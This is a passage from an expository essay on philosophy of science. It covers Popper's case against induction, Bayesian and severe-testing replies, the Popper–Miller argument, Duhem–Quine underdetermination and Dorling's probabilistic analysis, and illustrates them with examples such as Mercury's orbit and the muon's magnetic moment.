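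John Norton (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, finds the reason for this form of the argument in notes Popper wrote in the early 1930s. Popper worried that readers might dismiss Hume's charge of circularity as a paradox of self-reference, like "this sentence is false", and thought an infinite regress avoided this problem.

Popper argues that falling back on probability does not help, because a principle that makes laws only probable also needs a justification, and so does a principle that is itself only probable. This is an objection to anyone who claims that 0.1 is the correct value of P(H), but not to Bayes's theorem, which is pure mathematics.

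Many Bayesians make no such claim. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (Lee and Pawitan, 2020) describes how Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti interpreted probabilities as the rates at which a person would bet. If someone's rates for E and not-E don't add up to 1, an opponent can arrange bets that the person will lose whatever happens. Avoiding such losses restricts how a person's probabilities fit together but does not determine P(H). Subjective Bayesians can therefore avoid the regress, but they must accept that two people with different starting probabilities may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same successful prediction.

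Popper (1959) also argues, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that P(H) is zero for every universal law. He treats a law such as "all swans are white" as an endless list of statements about individual swans. If each statement has a probability of 0.99 and is independent of the others, the probability that 1,000 swans are all white is about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the number of swans grows without limit. The same happens for any probability below 1. Zero divided by P(E) is still zero, so no successful prediction could make the law more probable.

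Independence here means that the colour of one swan is no guide to the colour of the next, which a believer in induction denies. Popper replies that any connection between the swans would be a factual assumption, which has no place in pure logic. He also gives an argument that doesn't assume independence. If every possible number of white swans among n is equally probable, the probability that all n are white is 1/(n + 1), which also approaches zero as n grows.

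Lee and Pawitan discuss a calculation by the French mathematician Laplace that shows where this zero comes from. Laplace assumed that the sun had risen on 2,190,000 days, or about 6,000 years, and that every long-run frequency of sunrises was equally probable beforehand. The probability that it will rise tomorrow is then 0.9999995, but the probability that it will always rise is zero, because the starting assumption spreads the probability evenly over infinitely many frequencies and leaves none for a frequency of exactly 100 per cent.

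We could instead reserve a probability of 0.1 for the law and spread only the other 0.9 evenly. If the law is false, the probability of 99 successes in a row is then 1/100. So 99 successes raise the probability of the law from 0.1 to 0.92, as in the second row of the table.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys wanted to give every theory some positive probability. They imagined all the theories in a list, roughly from simplest to most complex, with probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Popper objected that simpler theories are less probable because they leave fewer possibilities open. A straight line, y = ax, is the special case of the curve y = ax + bx² where b is zero, and a special case cannot be more probable than the general one. This is true when the second theory lets b be zero, but if it requires b to be nonzero, the two theories exclude each other and the straight line can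 be more probable.

So the rules of probability do not force anyone to accept Popper's zero. But if P(H) is positive, each success divides the law's probability by the probability that success had, given the earlier successes. Since the law's probability can never exceed 1, Jeffreys inferred that after enough successes the next one must be almost certain. Anyone who gives the law a probability of even 0.1 is therefore already committed to treating the past as a guide to the future, which is what Popper wanted inductivists to justify.

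### Corroboration and severe tests

Popper thought that tests can highly corroborate a theory even if its probability is zero. An example with a die shows why he distinguished corroboration from probability. Someone throws the die and reports an even number. The report raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. It therefore supports "six" and counts against "not six", although "not six" is still twice as probable. This is a good objection to identifying support with probability, as Popper accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of doing, but not to measuring support by the rise in probability, as some Bayesians do.

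A deeper disagreement is about the aim of science. Popper thinks scientists want theories that rule out a lot, and the more a theory rules out, the less probable it is. A statement can be highly probable just because it rules out almost nothing.

In an appendix, Popper gives a formula for the degree of corroboration, here in its simpler version:

C(H, E) = [P(E|H) − P(E)] / [P(E|H) − P(H and E) + P(E)].

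For the two successful predictions in the table, this gives 0.45/1.45, or 0.31, and 0.891/1.009, or 0.88. A failed prediction gives −1, the lowest possible score. (The original, slightly more complicated version gives 0.30 and 0.88 for the successes.) If P(H) is zero and the other assumptions stay the same, the scores are 0.33 and 0.98, so a law can be well corroborated even if no evidence can make it probable.

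Popper adds that the formula's score measures corroboration only if E reports the results of sincere attempts to refute H, and that nobody can completely formalise sincerity.

The formula also fails to reward bold theories in the way Popper wanted. If we add to H an irrelevant claim that lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.01, and P(E) stays at 0.55, the score falls from 0.31 to 0.29. That is reasonable for an irrelevant addition, but Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, points out that the formula gives the less probable of any two hypotheses a lower score when P(E|H) and P(E) are the same for both. Sprenger also proves that if a measure depends only on P(H), P(E) and P(E|H), ignores irrelevant data, and never rewards irrelevant additions to a hypothesis, it can never give a bolder hypothesis a higher score than a safer one that predicted the evidence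 equally well.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the statistician David Cox also emphasise severe tests, but draw a stronger conclusion from them than Popper does. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (2006), they argue that a result can be evidence that a particular error is absent if the test would very probably have revealed it had it been present.

The hypothesis in the earlier example was that each electron from some apparatus has a 50 per cent chance of having spin up. If it is true, 65 or more spin-up electrons in a batch of 100 would occur less than twice in a thousand batches, so a result like that is strong evidence against it. A count of exactly 50 is good evidence that the chance is not 70 per cent, because if it were, a count that low would occur in fewer than one batch in ten thousand. The hypothesis has therefore passed a severe test for an error that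 large. But the same count is poor evidence that the chance is not 52 per cent, because a count of 50 or fewer would be quite common if it were.

These figures describe how often the test would give such results in repeated use, so they do not require a value for P(H). Popper regarded corroboration as a record of past performance and denied that even his own method was reliable. Mayo and Cox think that a statistical model lets us work out how reliable a test is. But we need evidence that the model is right, for example that the electrons don't influence one another. Popper could ask what justifies the inference from that evidence.

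Bayesians object that H can pass a severe test and still be improbable. If P(H) is 0.001, a successful prediction that had a 1 per cent chance of coming true if H was false raises that probability to only 0.09. The objection matters when the initial probability is known, as in screening for a rare disease. A new theory of gravity has no comparable figure, and Mayo's approach has the advantage of not needing one.

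### The Popper–Miller argument

Popper later argued that even when a prediction E raises the probability of a theory H, the rise is not inductive. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, begin by splitting H into two statements, "H or E" and "H or not-E", which together are logically equivalent to H. E entails "H or E", so its support for that statement is deductive. They take "H or not-E" to be the part of H that goes beyond E.

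Given E, "H or not-E" is true only if H is true, so its probability becomes P(H|E). Before the test, its probability was 1 − P(E and not-H). The change works out as

−P(not-H|E) × P(not-E),

which can never be positive. With P(H) at 0.1 and a prediction that had a probability of 0.01 if H was false, the figures are as follows.

| Statement | Before E | After E | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H or E | 0.109 | 1 | +0.891 |
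| H or not-E | 0.991 | 0.917 | −0.074 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.917 | +0.817 |

The changes in the first two rows always add up to the change in H, because at least one of the two statements must be true. On Popper and Miller's interpretation, E supports the part of H that it entails and counts against the rest. Ellery Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, quotes their conclusion that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive" and names Richard Jeffrey and I. J. Good among the early critics.

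Few critics dispute the mathematics. Their main reply, which Jeffrey made in 1984, is that "H or not-E" is not the part of H that goes beyond E. Suppose H is "all swans are white" and E is "the first 99 swans are white". H also entails "the hundredth swan is white", which seems to go beyond E. Yet E can raise that prediction's probability, from 0.5 to 0.99 on Laplace's assumption that every frequency is equally probable.

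Popper and Miller answered that a statement goes entirely beyond E only if it shares no content with E. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that a statement's content is the set of all its consequences except the tautologies. By this standard, the statement about the hundredth swan overlaps with E, because both entail "either the first 99 swans are white or the hundredth is". The strongest consequence of H that shares no content with E is "H or not-E".

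This answer is consistent, but it makes the result almost automatic. A statement shares no content with E only if not-E entails it. Such a statement is certain if E is false, so learning that E is true can never make it more probable. The definition alone therefore rules out inductive support. People who ask whether induction works usually want to know whether past white swans are a reason to expect another, and the proof doesn't settle that. Burke Townsend (1989), in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument*, criticises the argument's other half, its account of which part of the support is deductive.

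### Whether corroboration is a reason to rely on a theory

Engineers, doctors and governments need to know which predictions to act on. In *Rational Prediction* (1981), Salmon objected that Popper cannot help them. As Norton explains the objection, a theory gives us a reason to accept its predictions only if it is true or likely to be true, but Popper lets us say only that tests have not yet refuted it.

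Popper had already replied to this kind of objection in his 1972 book *Objective Knowledge*. He held that nobody has good reason to rely on any theory, but that since people have to act, it is rational to choose the best-tested one available. Sprenger likewise describes Popper's corroboration as a report of past performance that guides practical choices between hypotheses.

But past performance does not settle what to do next. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". If both laws have a probability of zero, as Popper believes, his formula gives them the same score, although they make different predictions about the emeralds nobody has examined. If a good record is no reason to expect success, it is hard to see why it is rational to choose the theory with the best record.

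In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, David Miller and Jonathan Lieberson disagreed about whether Popper's method needs reasons to support it. Miller had called it "utterly pointless" to require a method to justify its own success. Lieberson replied that asking for reasons, as opposed to proof, is not pointless. Lieberson seems to be right, at least when people have to act on the results.

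Norton thinks that Popper's response to the problem of induction was the most responsible one available in the 1930s, but that it fails as an account of science. One of Norton's examples is a 2008 publication in which the US National Academy of Sciences defends the theory of evolution. The Academy gives a prominent place to the discovery of *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, as a successful prediction. But in the chapter on the evidence, it argues directly from fossils, shared anatomy and DNA to common descent, and makes little use of successful predictions. It concludes that scientists no longer question whether evolution has occurred, which is a much stronger claim than that the theory has survived its tests so far.

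Norton's other example is the 2021 report on the science of climate change by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on more than 14,000 publications. The report rates many findings by probability, so that "very likely" means at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. It rates the warming of the upper ocean since the 1970s, for instance, as virtually certain. Norton doubts that governments would act on predictions if the only thing in their favour was that nobody had refuted the theory behind them.

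Norton also argues that corroboration relies on induction. Popper counts a success only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. That expectation is a judgment about an event nobody has yet observed. In the numerical example, the scores of 0.31 and 0.88 differ only because they assume different probabilities for E if H is false.

These examples are good evidence that scientists reason inductively, but Popper's regress argument was about whether they are justified in doing so. Norton answers that there is no universal principle of induction to justify, and that facts about each subject license the inferences made within it. This removes the single principle that Popper attacked. But, as with the licorice balls in the urn, the doubt then applies to the licensing fact, which someone has to establish by a further inference.

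## Duhem and Quine: which assumption failed, and which rival theories also fit

When a prediction fails, the full argument is "if H and K, then E; not E; therefore H and K are not both true". The mistake may be in H, in K or in both, so modus tollens refutes H only for someone who is sure of K. A successful prediction raises a separate problem, because other hypotheses may yield the same E. Philosophers call both situations "underdetermination", since the evidence leaves a choice open in each.

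### Duhem's argument from physics

John Worrall notes that the French physicist Pierre Duhem had explained the problem of failed predictions some thirty years before Popper wrote. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book, Duhem argues that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb stops moving can describe the result in everyday terms, but a physicist cannot interpret a single reading without relying on theories about the instruments.

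One of Duhem's examples concerns F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that the vibrations of polarised light are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced from this that dark and light bands should appear when a certain reflected beam crossed the incoming one. None appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by taking brightness to measure potential energy instead.

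Duhem also denied that physics has crucial experiments, which are meant to decide between two hypotheses by testing a case where their predictions differ. The standard example was a comparison of the speed of light in water and in air. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water. The wave theory implied the opposite. In 1850 Léon Foucault made the comparison with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water.

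Duhem had two objections to treating Foucault's experiment as proof that light is a wave. First, the experiment refuted the projectile theory only as a whole, including its assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. Duhem thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to. Second, even if the result had refuted the projectile hypothesis itself, light might have been neither projectiles nor waves. James Clerk Maxwell had since shown that it could be a periodic electrical disturbance. The argument "Light is projectiles or waves; it is not projectiles; therefore it is waves" is valid, but nobody could be sure of its first premise.

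Alejandro Cassini (2015) defends crucial experiments in a weaker sense. Foucault's result can be stated in terms that supporters of both theories accept, and such a result can confirm one theory and disconfirm its rival without being a sufficient reason to accept or reject either. Duhem could probably have agreed. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the projectile theory for years by adding corrections, gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem says Biot was not logically required to do so, but would have lacked "good sense" if he had held out longer. Duhem admits good sense is vague, and that both sides in a dispute may claim to have it.

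### Quine's wider claim

The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that we test our beliefs against experience together, as a connected web, rather than one at a time. He concluded that we can keep any statement if we change enough others, even if that means dismissing an observation as a hallucination. We might also have reason to revise any statement, including the laws of logic. Quine's example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every statement is either true or not true.

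Duhem was writing about physics and did not suggest revising logic. Quine's claim is also harder to assess, because "can keep" has two meanings. If it means only that no contradiction follows, the claim is true but does not show that keeping the statement is reasonable. If it means that keeping the statement is always as reasonable as giving it up, Quine needs an argument that suitable replacements for K exist and deserve belief. Larry Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) makes a similar complaint and concludes that the thesis is true only in its weak, harmless versions.

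### Neptune, Vulcan and the muon

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice responded to a failed prediction by keeping Newton's theory and changing K. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and worked out where the planet should be. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

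In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning about 38 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory could explain. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) He again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the Sun than Mercury. Astronomers searched for the planet, named Vulcan, for decades, and a few thought they had seen it, but nobody confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the extra motion, by then put at 43 seconds, without Vulcan. Le Verrier had reasoned in the same way both times, but the error was in K the first time and in H the second.

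Physicists have recently faced the same choice over the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetism is about 0.1 per cent stronger than the simplest theory implies, and the exact excess depends on every kind of particle, including any not yet discovered. Here H is the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. The table gives the excess in hundred-billionths.

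| | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measurement, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The gap shrank from about 260 units to about 40, which is less than the uncertainty of the new prediction. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, attribute almost all of the change in the prediction to one contribution, from particles made of quarks. In 2020 theorists inferred this contribution from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. A later collision experiment disagreed with earlier ones, so in 2025 they relied only on computer calculations from the theory of the force between quarks.

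The theorists changed K and kept H, but they did not simply choose a new value to fit the muon measurement. But they have not found the mistake in the old method. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that the old calculations still seem valid, so physicists must now explain why the two methods disagree. The agreement is also a weaker test of the Standard Model than it could be. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, estimate that the prediction must become four times as precise to make full use of the measurement.

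The measurement has its own auxiliary assumptions. For the newest data, Aguillard and colleagues applied corrections totalling 572 parts per billion, for effects such as stray electric fields and the up-and-down motion of the muons, while the final uncertainty was only 139 parts per billion. The team also found a sign error and two other problems in its earlier work, and shifted one previous result by 98 parts per billion, or about 11 of the table's units. The analysts worked with a hidden offset in the data until they had settled every correction, to avoid steering the result towards a favoured value.

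### Popper's rules against evasion

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper considers the objection that scientists can always evade a refutation by adding an ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis (one introduced only to save the theory), changing a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. He admits "the justice of this criticism" but replies that falsifiability was never meant to depend on logic alone. He defines the empirical method so that it excludes these evasions, and he presents this definition as a proposal for a convention.

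Later in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper gives his main rule, that scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. His example of a bad addition was the hypothesis that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, which physicists had introduced to explain why they could not detect the Earth's movement through the ether. Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that this hypothesis does have testable consequences. Popper accepted the correction but still thought the hypothesis less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

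The rule permits both of Le Verrier's proposals, since astronomers could work out from each where to look. That seems right, because Vulcan was a reasonable guess in 1859. The rule would have counted against a later claim that Vulcan existed but could not be detected. It therefore stops people from protecting H indefinitely, but it does not help them decide, when a prediction fails, whether H or K is more likely to be wrong.

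### Dorling's Bayesian answer

In 1979 Jon Dorling tried to answer that question with probabilities. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) restates the analysis. His example was the Moon, which astronomers had found was gradually speeding up. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to show that Newton's theory explained this, but in 1853 John Couch Adams found that Laplace's calculation was incomplete and that the theory explained only about six-tenths of the effect. Astronomers had counted the apparent success as a triumph for Newton but treated the failure as a minor embarrassment.

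Let H be Newton's theory and K the assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else changes the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If the rotation slows, days get longer and the Moon appears to speed up. Dorling gives H a probability of 0.9 and K a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent.

| H | K | Probability beforehand | Probability of the anomaly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
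| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of H after the anomaly is (0.018 + 0.002 × 0)/0.02006, or about 0.90, and the probability of K is 0.00006/0.02006, or about 0.003. The anomaly hardly changes the probability of Newton's theory but makes the assumption about the Earth's rotation very improbable.

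The 0.05 is Dorling's estimate of the chance that an unknown influence on the Earth would produce an effect of the right sign and size. The 0.001 is one-fiftieth of that, because Dorling estimates that only about 2 per cent of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, would have made the Moon speed up by roughly the right amount. Most of the rivals implied no lasting speed-up, and others implied far too much.

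Dorling thinks that this 2 per cent is mainly responsible for the result. Changing the inputs shows that this is only partly true.

| H before | K before | Probability of the anomaly if only K is true | H after | K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

When scientists start out confident in H, it survives even if its rivals explain the anomaly better. If they are more confident in K at the start, H's survival depends on how well its rivals explain the anomaly. The third row supports Dorling's more surprising conclusion, that the more probable assumption can be the one disconfirmed. If H's rivals had made the anomaly certain, H would have fallen to 0.23 even from a starting probability of 0.9, and K would have risen to 0.75.

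Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that Dorling has reconstructed the astronomers' judgment without showing that it was right. If we swap H and K in the calculation, K remains probable and the probability of Newton's theory drops to 0.003. Mayo also thinks 0.003 is too low for K. The anomaly gave astronomers a reason not to blame Newton's theory until they had ruled out an error in K, but it was not positive evidence that the tides were responsible.

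This is a strong objection. After the anomaly, H and K cannot both be true, so anyone who still gives H a probability of 0.90 must give K at most 0.10, whatever they know about tides. Dorling's calculation shows what astronomers with those opinions should have concluded. To learn whether they were right, someone had to investigate the Earth's rotation separately. Sprenger gives a similar reply to Duhem and Quine, arguing that scientists confirm H relative to K and can then test the claims in K against other parts of the theory. Those tests need assumptions too, but an error in K is easier to detect when different experiments rely on different assumptions.

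### Glymour's proof

Background assumptions also cause trouble when predictions succeed. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that on the simple H-D definition, any true E confirms almost any H. For example, suppose E is "this coin landed heads" and H is "the Moon is hollow". Since the coin did land heads, the statement K, "if the Moon is hollow, this coin landed heads", is true when we read "if" as the material conditional.

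1. H and K are consistent, because H and E could both be true, and K would then be true as well.
2. H and K together entail E.
3. K alone does not entail E, because K would also be true if the Moon were solid and the coin had landed tails.

So the coin confirms that the Moon is hollow, relative to K. The proof works for any H and E that could both be true and could both be false. Glymour concluded that the H-D account was hopeless.

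Sprenger replies that the proof counts E twice. We believe K only because we have seen the coin, and then we use the coin again as evidence for H. A calculation supports this reply. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.1, E has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent. Learning K lowers the probability of H to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, because K rules out the case in which the Moon is hollow and the coin lands tails. Learning E then raises it back to 0.1, so E supports H relative to K only by reversing the drop that K caused.

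The reply requires adding to the definition that our reasons for believing K must not depend on E. This requirement is sensible, but Hempel would not have liked it, because it makes confirmation depend on how we came to know K as well as on what the sentences entail.

### What could separate rival theories

Even with an acceptable K, several hypotheses may yield the same E, as "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" do. The most direct remedy is to find a prediction on which they differ. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that Mercury's extra motion would follow if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of Newton's 2. For Mercury this worked as well as Einstein's theory later did, but it also implied a change in the Moon's orbit that Ernest Brown's calculations ruled out in 1903.

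Many philosophers also give extra weight to evidence that nobody used in building the theory, whether or not it was already known. Mercury's extra motion had been known for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, but general relativity has no adjustable number that he could have set to produce 43 seconds. Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury, and a believer in Vulcan could likewise choose the planet's mass and orbit. Both could have fitted a different figure too, so their success with Mercury did not test their hypotheses. By the standard of severe tests, Mercury's motion supports Einstein's theory but hardly supports Hall's.

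Einstein had tried an earlier version of the theory on Mercury and obtained only 18 seconds, which was one of his reasons for abandoning that version. So Mercury's orbit influenced which theory he chose, even though nobody adjusted the final theory to fit it.

Simplicity is a less reliable guide. Hall's law changes one number in a familiar formula, while Einstein's theory requires much harder mathematics but no number chosen to fit Mercury's orbit, so which is simpler depends on what we count. Einstein's theory has a clearer advantage in explanation, because the same equations account for Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the fall of a stone. But Semmelweis's first hypothesis also explained several different facts, and it was false. Simplicity and explanation may both be good reasons to prefer a theory, but someone who doubts that the world is simple or unified will want evidence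 that these criteria lead to the truth.

### Permanent rivals and unconceived ones

Some philosophers argue that every theory has rivals that no possible observation could distinguish from it. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that two theories that agree about everything observable today may disagree tomorrow. As Duhem noted, theories yield predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, and scientists keep acquiring new assumptions and instruments. Nobody can therefore be sure that two theories will always agree about everything observable, but this does not show that every such pair will eventually disagree. Newton's theory, for instance, implies that no mechanical experiment could reveal whether the whole universe is at rest or moving steadily in one direction.

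Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favour one of two theories with the same observable consequences, because a theory can gain support from evidence that is not among its consequences. For example, the theory of continental drift implies both that regions once had different climates and that old rocks should be magnetised in unexpected directions. Magnetic measurements support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, which entails nothing about magnetism.

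The example is persuasive, but Samir Okasha objected that the general principle behind it allows a consequence to support a theory and the theory, in turn, to support another consequence. This combination is what let a raven confirm Hooke's law. Laudan and Leplin need a restriction that admits continental drift but excludes arbitrary conjunctions, and Gemes tried to supply one.

P. Kyle Stanford's argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) applies even if later evidence could decide between the rival theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every alternative they have considered, but this is reliable only if the true theory is likely to be among those they considered. Stanford argues from history that it often has not been. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that the parts of the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive organs. He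 did not seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, an idea that fitted the evidence of the time at least as well.

Laudan and Leplin's reply does not answer this argument. New evidence may well separate a current theory from a rival nobody has thought of, but until someone thinks of it, scientists will overestimate the support for the current theory. Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, describes how the move from Newton to Einstein led people to think this had happened with Newton's theory, because for two centuries an undiscovered theory would have fitted the observations just as well.

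A defender of current science can say that there are more researchers today than in Darwin's time, and that they explore more alternatives than he did. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may discourage radical ideas. Neither side has a good way to measure how many serious alternatives remain unconceived. Bayesians face the same difficulty, because those alternatives belong to not-H, and nobody can calculate the probability of E under a theory nobody has stated. Dorling's astronomers assigned a probability of only 0.1 to all the rivals to Newton's theory, known and unknown.

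That figure looks too low if H means that Newton's theory is exactly true. But Dorling takes H to mean that the theory is accurate enough to predict the motions of the Moon and planets, and Einstein's theory gives almost the same predictions for most of those motions. Stanford's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a successful theory correctly describes what gravity is than against the claim that its predictions will be nearly right in the kinds of cases scientists have tested.
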